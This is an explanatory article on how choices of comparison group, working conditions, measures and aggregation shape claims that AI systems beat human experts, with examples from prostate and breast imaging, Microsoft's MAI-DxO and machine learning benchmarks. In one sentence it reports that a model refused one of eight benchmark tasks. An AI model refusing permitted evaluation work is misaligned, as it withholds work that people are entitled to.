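# Analyst choices in claims that AI systems beat human experts

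## What does it mean to say that an AI system beats human experts?

Researchers and companies often compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with people who do the same work for a living, such as radiologists who look for tumours, forecasters who estimate the probability of political events, and board game champions. When the system scores higher, the public usually hears simply that AI beats the experts. The result depends on decisions about whom to test, which tasks to use, and how to mark the answers. Other, equally reasonable decisions can turn the win into a draw or a loss.

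### The parts of one claim

A typical example is ecancer's *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists*, a news item about a careful and well-documented study called PI-CAI. In that study, reported in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024), an AI system and 62 radiologists assessed the same 400 MRI examinations. The system's ROC area, a measure of accuracy, was 0.91, and the radiologists' was 0.86. The paper and the protocol for the study's successor, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), include details that the headline omits.

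| Part of the claim | In the PI-CAI study |
|---|---|
| System | Five algorithms combined, working from the scans plus the patient's age, prostate volume and PSA (a blood marker) |
| Sample of tasks | 400 examinations from four Dutch and Norwegian centres, 133 of them with clinically significant cancer |
| Comparison group (the people) | 62 radiologists from 20 countries, with a median of 7 years' experience of prostate MRI |
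| Conditions | A reader study: a fixed set of images, with no patient history and no colleagues to consult |
| Marking rule | Tissue examination and at least three years of follow-up |
| Aggregation rule | One ROC area for the system against one for the pool of radiologists |
| Margin (a difference too small to matter) | 0.05 |

The AI system's lead disappeared when Saha and colleagues compared it with the readings that hospital radiologists had made when the patients first came in, this time on all 1,000 test cases. When both found the same share of cancers, the system correctly cleared 68.9% of the men without significant cancer and the hospital radiologists 69.0%. Diagnostic Imaging (2024), a trade publication, quotes the researchers' explanation that the hospital radiologists had the patient's history, their colleagues' advice and familiarity with the local scanning protocol. The conditions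 in the reader study did not all favour the AI system, though. According to PI-CAI's *Reader Study* page, the radiologists scored each case first from the kind of images the system used and then from a fuller set. The same system can therefore be described as better than radiologists who have no patient history and no colleagues to consult, and as level with hospital care.

The marking rule matters as much. The table's tissue examinations and follow-up are the reference standard, the source that the researchers treat as the truth. The successor study often lacks such a standard, because men with a clear scan do not usually have a biopsy. In one of its three patient groups, 67% of the men have no tissue result or follow-up that could expose a missed cancer. Saha and colleagues therefore gave up testing whether the system is more accurate and plan to test whether it is "interchangeable", meaning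 that it agrees with the diagnosis made in normal care at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. A system could pass that test while making the same mistakes as the radiologists.

A result for one system does not carry over to another. In UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), Anindo Saha said that a Siemens prototype had also done better than the radiologists, but that such prototypes are not the algorithms in companies' commercial packages.

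### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. PI-CAI's radiologists scored each scan on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion, and a score of 3 or more counted as a positive call. A rule like this, which turns an answer into a number, is called an outcome encoding. The radiologists averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. This means they found about 119 of the 133 cancers and missed 14, and they cleared about 154 of the other 267 men and raised 113 false alarms.

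A reader can raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, and vice versa; flagging every scan gives perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. The paper therefore reports the system's advantage in two ways. When set to match the radiologists' specificity, the system found 6.8% more cancers, a difference of eight or nine men. When set to match their sensitivity, it raised half as many false alarms, about 56 instead of 113. ecancer's report joined the two gains with the word "Additionally", which suggests that a hospital could have both in full, but no single setting of the system delivers both.

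The analyst decides how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and that choice can determine whether the AI or the experts come out ahead. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared licensed software with routine radiologist readings in 959 patients, 830 of whom had significant cancer. The radiologists found about 797 of the cancers and the software about 758. Of the 129 men without significant cancer, the radiologists correctly cleared 27 and the software 48. The radiologists made more correct calls overall, 85.9% to 84.0%, but the software had the higher average of sensitivity and specificity, about 64% to 58%. That average gives equal weight to the groups with and without significant cancer. The ROC areas, 0.763 and 0.739, did not differ significantly.

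The ROC area (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a system gives scores of 90, 60 and 30 to three patients with cancer, and 50 and 20 to two without. The patient with cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. PI-CAI's 400 cases form 35,511 such pairs, so a gap of 0.05 means about 1,800 more pairs in the right order. However, the area includes cut-offs that no hospital would use.

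Forecasters answer with probabilities, which are usually evaluated with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same four questions and three of the events happen. One says 70% every time and scores (3 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.19. The other says 95% every time and scores (3 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 4 = 0.23. Both favoured the correct outcome on three of the four questions, but the second scores worse because of overconfidence. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

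All these figures would shift a little with a different sample, so a difference needs a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. (The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.) Suppose an AI system and a doctor read the same 100 scans. The system alone is right on 12, the doctor alone is right on 6, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, so the system's accuracy is 0.06 higher. The standard error of this difference is √(12 + 6 − 6²/100) / 100 = 0.042, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.022 to 0.142. The interval includes zero, so these scans don't show that the system is better. With the same proportions, 1,000 scans would narrow the interval to between 0.034 and 0.086, which excludes zero, and would show that the system is better.

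Researchers call a system "non-inferior" when the whole interval lies above minus the margin, meaning the data rule out a deficit large enough to matter. The system in the example is non-inferior with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.02. In PI-CAI's reader study, the interval for the difference in ROC area began at 0.02, above zero, so the system was superior. In the comparison with hospital readings, the interval for the difference in specificity reached down to −0.04, which is within the margin of 0.05 and would ordinarily be enough for non-inferiority. The paper nonetheless reports that non-inferiority was not confirmed, and gives the system's lower specificity as the reason. Saha told UroToday that the shortfall came to one additional false positive.

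A looser margin makes it easier to conclude that an AI system is non-inferior to experts. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a British validation study, called its software non-inferior with an ROC area of 0.91 against the radiologists' 0.95, because it accepted a difference of 10%. With PI-CAI's margin of 0.05, the software would have passed only if the confidence interval extended no more than 0.01 beyond the measured gap of 0.04.

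### Forking paths

PI-CAI's researchers wrote down their main hypotheses and margin beforehand and entered the study in a public register. Many researchers make such choices only once they have the data, which causes a different problem because it makes false positives more likely. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for open choices such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and which conditions to compare. To show the danger, they ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported it truthfully. Students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who had heard another song. The difference was statistically significant, even though a song cannot change anyone's age.

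By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect and counted how often a flexible researcher would still find one. They started from two groups of 20 observations each.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
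| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher with all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. Researchers who compare AI systems with experts have close equivalents of these freedoms. They can choose among several accuracy measures, recruit more experts, adjust for experience, or analyze subgroups of readers. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that machine learning researchers can also choose the performance metric or the dataset after seeing the results.

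The simulation describes someone who tries several analyses and keeps the one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem remains even when the researcher runs a single analysis. If a researcher makes all the decisions about exclusions, coding and comparisons (φ) before seeing the data (*y*), the test is T(*y*; φ) and the 5% guarantee holds. A researcher who "fishes" computes many versions and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, T(*y*; φ(*y*)): they run one test, but their choice of test depends on the data, and different data would have led them to another. The guarantee fails here too, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with different data.

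The prostate comparison with 959 patients shows how naturally the choice of measure can depend on the data. An analyst who notices that 86.5% of the patients have cancer has a standard reason to distrust the plain share of correct calls and to average sensitivity and specificity instead. That single analysis, run honestly, puts the software ahead. If the software had led on the plain share, the same analyst might never have looked for a reason to switch. Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity does little damage where real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise. It should worry a reader most when an AI system leads by a point or two on a few hundred cases.

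Honest analysts can get different results from the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same football records, covering 146,028 player-referee pairs, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference and 1.31 means odds 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not readily explain the spread in estimates.

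The teams disagreed, but none found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the two largest estimates had very wide intervals. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) shows a similar pattern across 100 published studies, each with at least five independent reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses reproduced the original result within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion and just 2% found the opposite. Analysts' choices more often affect whether an effect is found than which direction it takes. This is still a serious problem for a claim that an AI system beats human experts, because the claim fails if the effect disappears.

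The football teams' results may have varied partly because the teams interpreted a loosely worded question differently. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI programs analyse the football data and two other datasets, and told each program exactly which quantity to estimate. A second AI program excluded invalid runs, about a third of nearly 5,000. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and they changed with the instructions the programs received. In a dataset from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between programs told that it was implausible and programs urged to hunt for support. AI has made it easy to produce many defensible analyses and choose among them.

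A defensible choice made after seeing the data is neither fraud nor error, though people often hear an accusation when told that a result depended on the analyst's choices. Fraud means deliberately inventing readings or hiding those that contradict the claim. An error is a slip that its author would correct on noticing it, such as a bug in the code or ecancer's "Additionally". Simmons and colleagues attribute even the habit of reporting only what "worked" to ambiguity and the wish for a result, not to malice, but a researcher who knows how the habit affects results and continues is harder to excuse.

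An audit of the raw records can expose fraud, and a colleague who reruns the analysis on the same data will catch many errors. Rerunning doesn't show how much the result depends on a defensible choice, because the same code returns the same answer. Only a different reasonable analysis can show that. Multiverse analysis applies this idea by running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results.

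Pre-registration, which means publishing the rules before anyone knows the results, stops researchers from fitting their choices to the data, but it doesn't ensure that the choices are good. PI-CAI fixed its margin in advance, and its verdict still changed depending on which people the AI was compared with. Researchers comparing AI systems with experts have the most latitude in four choices: which people the system has to beat, under what conditions they and the system work, what counts as a right answer or a win, and which rule combines the scores into one verdict.

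## Which people does the AI system have to beat?

The "experts" in a headline may be doctors still in training or a panel of leading specialists. The possible comparison groups can be roughly ranked by expertise, and beating each one supports a different claim. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested people from most of these groups on 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. A person was counted as right if any of their first three suggestions matched a diagnosis that the case's author had in mind.

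| Comparison group | What a win over it shows | Cases right in Barnett and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| General public | The system does better than people with no training | Not tested |
| Trainees | The system has passed the level of people who are still learning the job | Medical students 55.8%, residents and fellows (doctors in further training) 65.5% |
| Practitioners | The system does better than the person most clients or patients would see | Fully qualified doctors 63.9% |
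| Specialists | The system does better than the people to whom practitioners refer hard cases | Specialists, on cases in their own field, 66.3% |
| Best individual | Nobody who took the test does better alone | Not reported |
| Panel or crowd with pooled answers | The system does better than people can do by combining their judgments | Groups of nine 85.6% |

Pooling several people's answers raised accuracy far more than seniority did. Doctors in training did slightly better than fully qualified ones, though chance could explain the difference, and specialists were barely ahead of either group. Barnett and colleagues pooled answers by giving each person's first suggested diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then taking the three diagnoses with the highest totals. Two people pooled this way were right on about 75% of cases. Groups of nine non-specialists scored 85.5%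 on cases in the specialists' own fields.

An AI system that solved 75% of these cases would beat the average person in every group, including specialists. It would only tie with two people chosen at random and would clearly lose to nine.

### The average expert and the best expert

Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds score between 40 and 60. An AI system that scores 60 beats about 84% of these experts. If ten of them take the test, however, the best of the ten will score about 65 on average, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of them beats the system. The expected best score keeps rising as more experts take the test.

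| Experts who take the test | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 50 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 75.1 |

The system would probably beat the best of three experts but lose to the best of five, even though both groups come from the same population. "Better than the best expert" therefore means little unless the analyst says how many experts took part.

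The top score is also partly due to luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in experts' scores, the top scorer in a group of ten would be expected to fall from about 65 to about 58 on a second test, behind a system that reliably scores 60. An analyst who wants to compare a system with the best person, rather than the best performance, can use one test to identify that person and another to make the comparison.

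*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts choose and interpret machine learning experiments. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing the data on which to train a small language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

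Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure divides the computing time the human baseline needs to reach a score by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the ratio is 2. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its ratio on the other seven was almost the same (2.25).

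Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. At least two experts attempted each task, and the average was three, so a model had to beat roughly the best of three people with relevant research experience, not the best of 24. A model's score is an average over six attempts per task, so the comparison is between a typical attempt by the model and the best attempt by a few people.

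The ratio would be higher against the average expert than against the best of three. Jaffe and Sherburn do not give that figure, but a rough estimate is possible. The best of three experts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the typical expert. If an expert one standard deviation above typical needs half as much computing time, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the typical expert. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three would then be about 4.1 times as efficient as the typical expert.

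If all 24 experts had attempted every task, the best of them would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above the typical expert, or about 3.9 times as efficient. The model's lead over the best expert would then shrink to a factor of about 1.07. If the experts differed less, so that one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of 1.5, the model would be 3.2 times as efficient as the typical expert and 1.5 times as efficient as the best of 24. The true spread is unknown, though Jaffe and Sherburn report that human performance varied widely.

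Jaffe and Sherburn's published confidence interval shows how much the ratio might change with other tasks or other runs of the model, but not with other experts, because they repeatedly resampled the tasks and the models' attempts while holding the experts' results fixed. The choice of experts matters even more for their second measure, the final score regardless of computing time. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. One stronger expert on a few of the tasks could have erased that lead.

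### Who counts as an expert

In medical studies, the size of an AI system's lead can change several times over depending on whether it is compared with specialists or ordinary practitioners. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI in breast screening, including a South Korean study that separates the two groups unusually clearly. That study, *Improving the Performance of Radiologists Using Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection Support Software* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), tested a commercial program from Lunit on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 200 women, half of whom had cancer. Five breast specialists and five general radiologists read the same images. The program's ROC area was 0.915.

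| Comparison group | ROC area | The program's lead |
|---|---|---|
| General radiologists, average of five | 0.684 | 0.231 |
| All ten radiologists, average | 0.748 | 0.167 |
| Breast specialists, average of five | 0.813 | 0.102 |
| Best specialist | 0.839 | 0.076 |

The program scored higher in every comparison, and even the best specialist's score fell below the program's confidence interval of 0.876 to 0.954. The claim that it beat these ten people on this test is well supported, but its lead over the general radiologists was three times its lead over the best specialist.

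The gap between the two groups of radiologists may partly reflect effort, since the specialists spent an average of 83 seconds on each examination and the general radiologists 35. Three of the authors, including the two lead authors, were Lunit employees. They helped to design the study and analyse the results but did not collect or read the mammograms.

Lee and colleagues defined a specialist as someone who read more than 3,000 mammograms a year. Their specialists had 4 to 19 years of experience in breast imaging, and their general radiologists were 1 to 10 years out of training. Altobelli and colleagues' summary calls the general radiologists "inexperienced" in mammography, although some had practised for years.

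Other researchers define expertise differently. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* defines a senior radiologist as one with more than three years of experience, so some of the Korean generalists might have qualified. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, the comparison group of 14 people described as radiologists included a resident and a medical student.

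A tougher test of the Lunit program came from Britain, where people who read mammograms for the national screening programme must read at least 5,000 a year. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a later version of the program with 1,258 of these readers. The program scored 0.942 and the average reader 0.878, a lead of 0.064. The images were different, so the gap between this lead and the Korean one cannot be attributed to the readers alone. Lunit funded the article but had no role in producing it.

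About 40% of the British readers were radiographers with advanced training, not doctors. A definition of expertise based on medical qualifications would exclude them, even though they do the job in question. For a decision about screening, the work people do is a better measure of expertise than their title.

AI does not always beat specialists at mammography, despite the program's wins. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, an AI model scored 0.89, while general radiologists scored 0.94 and breast specialists 0.96. The model did about as well as radiologists with less than five years of experience. In a study by Sasaki that Altobelli and colleagues cover, human readers also outscored AI, 0.816 to 0.706.

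### Recruitment and sample size

How researchers recruit experts affects how well those experts represent the profession. The British readers took the test as part of compulsory quality checks, so the group included people who would not have volunteered for a study. Barnett and colleagues' participants had chosen to practise on a website, and more than a third solved only one case in the sample. Volunteers may be keener than their colleagues, or may take an exercise without patients less seriously than their work. Jaffe and Sherburn chose people with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. This group is a strong baseline but doesn't represent the average machine learning researcher.

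A small sample gives an uncertain baseline even when the experts are well chosen. In the earlier example, where experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10, a study with five experts would estimate the average expert's score with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either way. If those five averaged 50, the study would not show that a system scoring 60 is better than the average expert. With ten experts, the interval would narrow to about 7 points either way, which is enough to show it. Recruiting more experts makes it easier to show that a system beats the average expert, but it also tends to raise the top score, which the system must exceed to beat the best one.

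*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and found that many studies tested too few people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks them to justify using a human figure that is neither the average nor the same measure as the model's.

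### Panels and crowds

The specialists' 0.813 in the Korean study is the average of five separate scores, so it reflects how a typical specialist performs alone. A panel combines its members' answers before being scored, and its score is often higher.

If nine experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 90.1% of the time. This is the chance that at least five are right, which is the sum of C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from nine. An AI system that is right 85% of the time would beat each expert by 15 points but lose to the panel by about 5. Panels of three, five and seven would be right about 78%, 84% and 87% of the time, so the system would beat a panel of five and lose to a panel of seven.

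The panel's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. Experts often make the same ones because they trained in the same way, read the same blurred scan or rely on the same news reports. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions all nine experts follow the same clue and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other questions their mistakes are independent. The panel's accuracy is then 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.901, or about 85%, the same as the AI system's. If the experts share a clue on half of the questions, the panel's accuracy drops to 80% and the system beats it, even though each expert is still right 70% of the time.

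The same thing happens when people average numerical estimates, such as probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all n experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with the same correlation, r. Their average is then as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.25, the average of nine experts is as precise as that of three independent ones, and adding more experts can never make it more precise than that of four. The average of a large crowd can therefore be much easier to beat than the crowd's size suggests.

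A majority vote can also fail because its members are too weak. It helps only when they are right more than half the time, and below that level a larger group does worse. In the Korean study, a majority of the ten radiologists found and correctly located 57 of the 100 cancers, about the same as the average radiologist's 56.8%. This is probably partly because the general radiologists located only 45.4%. The vote may still have prevented some false alarms, which this count leaves out. The program located 79 cancers, beating the panel and the average radiologist by about the same margin on this measure.

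Some people object that it is unfair to require an AI system to beat a pooled crowd, because a crowd can outperform every person in it and is therefore itself superhuman. They are right when the claim is about individuals. A system that is right 85% of the time beats an expert who is right 70% of the time, even if a panel is right 90% of the time. Calling that system worse than human experts without mentioning the panel would be misleading.

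But many institutions already combine several people's judgments. Barnett and colleagues note that hospitals routinely use team rounds, case conferences and tumour boards, where specialists discuss a patient's cancer. Most European breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and forecasting organisations often use the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Replacing a lone expert with a system that is right 85% of the time would cut errors from 30 to 15 in every 100 cases, but replacing the panel of nine with the same system would raise them from 10 to 15.

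Few hospitals could spare a panel of nine for every patient. Where the realistic alternative to an AI system is one tired doctor, that doctor is the right comparison. However, developers often combine several algorithms into one system. The PI-CAI system combined five, while the radiologists in its reader study worked alone. Comparing the combined system with the pooled readings of a panel would have treated both sides the same way.

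## Did the people and the AI system work under the same conditions?

The same doctor will diagnose more patients correctly with an hour and a textbook than with ten minutes and no books. A human baseline therefore depends on the conditions people worked under, and an analyst who changes those conditions changes the score the AI system has to beat.

| Condition | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|
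| Time | A short limit favours the side that starts faster, and a long one favours the side that keeps improving |
| Tools | People without reference books rely on memory, while a language model's training has already covered much of the same material |
| Money | Pay can affect how hard people try, and a budget for tests or computing limits what either side can find out |
| Training | People do better after practising with the test's software, and developers can tune a system on similar cases |
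| Attempts | A side that may answer several times has more chances to be right |
| Information | A side that sees the whole case file has an easier task than one that must ask for each fact |

### Equal conditions and realistic conditions

Equal conditions give both sides the same information, tools, time and number of attempts, while realistic conditions let each side work as it would in practice. PI-CAI made comparisons close to both kinds. Its AI system did better than the human readers in the reader study but only about as well as the hospital readings.

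The right conditions depend on whether a comparison is meant to test ability or inform a decision. To find out whether a system reasons better than doctors do from the same facts, researchers have to give both the same facts. A hospital manager considering a system needs a comparison under realistic conditions, which shows how patients would fare with it compared with current care. In current care, doctors can consult textbooks and colleagues, but some are tired and have too many patients, so realistic conditions don't always favour the people.

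Making one condition equal can make another unequal. Equal time favors a system that reads and writes many times faster than a person. Identical formats can also favor one side. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which the AI worked from text alone, and the researchers stressed that clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Giving both sides only text would leave out these skills, which doctors use every day. Sometimes the test needs to restrict the AI, for example by capping how fast it may act in the video game StarCraft II or blocking news published after the event it is forecasting.

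### Microsoft's diagnosis system

The test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) shows how one condition can change a baseline. MAI-DxO has a language model play five doctors on a panel, including one who ranks the possible diseases and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system must ask for any other information, such as the patient's travel history or a CT scan, before committing to one diagnosis. A second language model has the case file and releases a finding only on request, and a third grades the diagnosis against the published one.

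Twenty-one generalist physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, used the same chat interface. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases and were right 19.9% of the time on average. The best physician reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored between 80% and 85.5% in its main versions, which differed in their spending on tests.

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. One sensible reason was that the cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answers. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, and some search engines now display AI-written summaries. But doctors look things up at work, and Nori and colleagues list the ban as a limitation.

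The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with a baffling patient would usually return to the problem over several days. The developers could refine MAI-DxO on the 248 older cases. The AI's headline score covers all 304 cases and the physicians' covers only the newest 56, but this probably didn't favor the AI, because AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases. Spending doesn't explain the gap in accuracy either, since one version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right at about $2,400 per case, while the physicians averaged $2,963.

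*Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the physicians' scores with and without reference materials.

| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | Not tested | 36% |
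| MAI-DxO on the same journal's cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| More typical emergency department cases | Not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, physicians 47% |
| Language models behind the best results | o3 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |

The references seem to account for almost all of the rise in the physicians' score from about 20% to 36%, because physicians without them scored 22% in the new version. References closed 14 points of the 61-point gap with MAI-DxO, a little under a quarter. MAI-DxO's score hardly changed, even though newer language models had replaced the old one.

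References do not explain the remaining 47 points. Some of that gap probably reflects the choice of people, since specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard and neither version of the study tested them. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or a hospital-like team. The doctors may also have tried less hard than usual because no patient's health depended on their answers. But part of the lead probably comes from the AI system's real advantage in breadth, since the cases span all of medicine and no single doctor can master all of it.

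The lead was 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work. The journal's cases are a poor guide to everyday practice because they are unusually difficult and every patient turns out to be ill, so they can't be used to measure how often a system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

The newer study also raises the question of what counts as a realistic comparison now that doctors can use AI. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5, with a short prompt and no simulated panel, solved 78.9% of the hard cases. The panel added about four points. With GPT-5.5, it raised the score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases it made little difference with either model. A doctor who copied GPT-5's answers would have scored more than twice as high as the physicians with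 references. Doctors do not always take a model's advice, so doctors using GPT-5 might score lower than GPT-5 alone, but MAI-DxO's lead over them could still be much smaller than 47 points.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians doing their normal jobs, under working conditions that neither version of the simulation could reproduce.

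### Time budgets

The time allowed can reverse a result. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning tasks. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total budget of two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents.

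Both results are correct. The agents could write and test code within minutes. People needed time to understand the problem, but they gained more from each extra hour. The two-hour result matters to someone who wants a quick first version, but the 32-hour result is a better guide to research, where projects last for weeks.

However, no expert worked on a task for 32 hours. Each attempt lasted eight hours, so METR estimated the experts' performance at the longer budget by taking the best of several attempts, and it did the same with shorter runs by the agents. An expert who spent four eight-hour days on one task could have built on the first day's progress and might have done better.

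Experts had the advantage at long time budgets in 2024, but in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests, which had a 40-hour limit on computing time, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts. The tasks were different from RE-Bench's, and the limit applied to the chip's time, not the person's. An AI agent wrote the code for both sides, so slower programming could not hold the experts back.

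### Several attempts

METR builds long budgets with best-of-k sampling, in which a system makes k attempts and only the best one counts. If a system is right 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the system is right at least once about 92% of the time.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is right | 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

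In a fair comparison, both sides get the same number of attempts. An expert who is right 60% of the time would beat this system if each had one attempt. If the system had five attempts and the expert had one, the system would appear to win by 92% to 60%. With five independent attempts each, the expert would lead again, being right at least once 99% of the time.

The 92% is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. A programmer can often do this by running each program against a set of tests. A doctor with five diagnoses usually can't, and the patient needs one treatment. A diagnosis picked at random from the five would be right 40% of the time. If the doctor accepted a diagnosis only when at least three of the five attempts agreed on it, the accepted diagnosis would be right in about 32% of all cases.

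Attempts by the same system are rarely independent. Suppose a system always fails on half of the questions and is right 80% of the time on the others. It averages 40% on one attempt, but five attempts would raise its score only to about 50%, because repetition doesn't help with questions it always fails.

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), a model and a group of clinicians could each list up to ten possible diagnoses. The model's list included the correct one in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for unassisted clinicians. The model's first choice was correct in 29% of cases. Both sides had the same limit of ten guesses, but the 59% and 34% scores are not comparable with MAI-DxO's, which depends on a single final diagnosis.

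MAI-DxO's highest score in the preprint, 85.5%, also came from repeated attempts. Several simulated panels worked on each case, and another panel chose the final diagnosis. This is legitimate because that last panel didn't have the answer key. Compared with a single panel with no spending limit, the method raised accuracy by 3.6 points, but it also raised the average cost per case from $4,735 to $7,184, and a real patient would have to go through the extra tests.

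### Questions that the system has already seen

Nori and colleagues did not let physicians use search engines because the answers were online. Those answers may also have been in the language models' training data. To check whether this helped MAI-DxO, the researchers compared its results on the older cases with its results on the 56 newest, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. It did about as well on both, so memorized answers probably explain little of its lead.

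Contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, is a particular risk with public tests. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers have often cited it when claiming that a model matched or beat human experts. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in three ways. They used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

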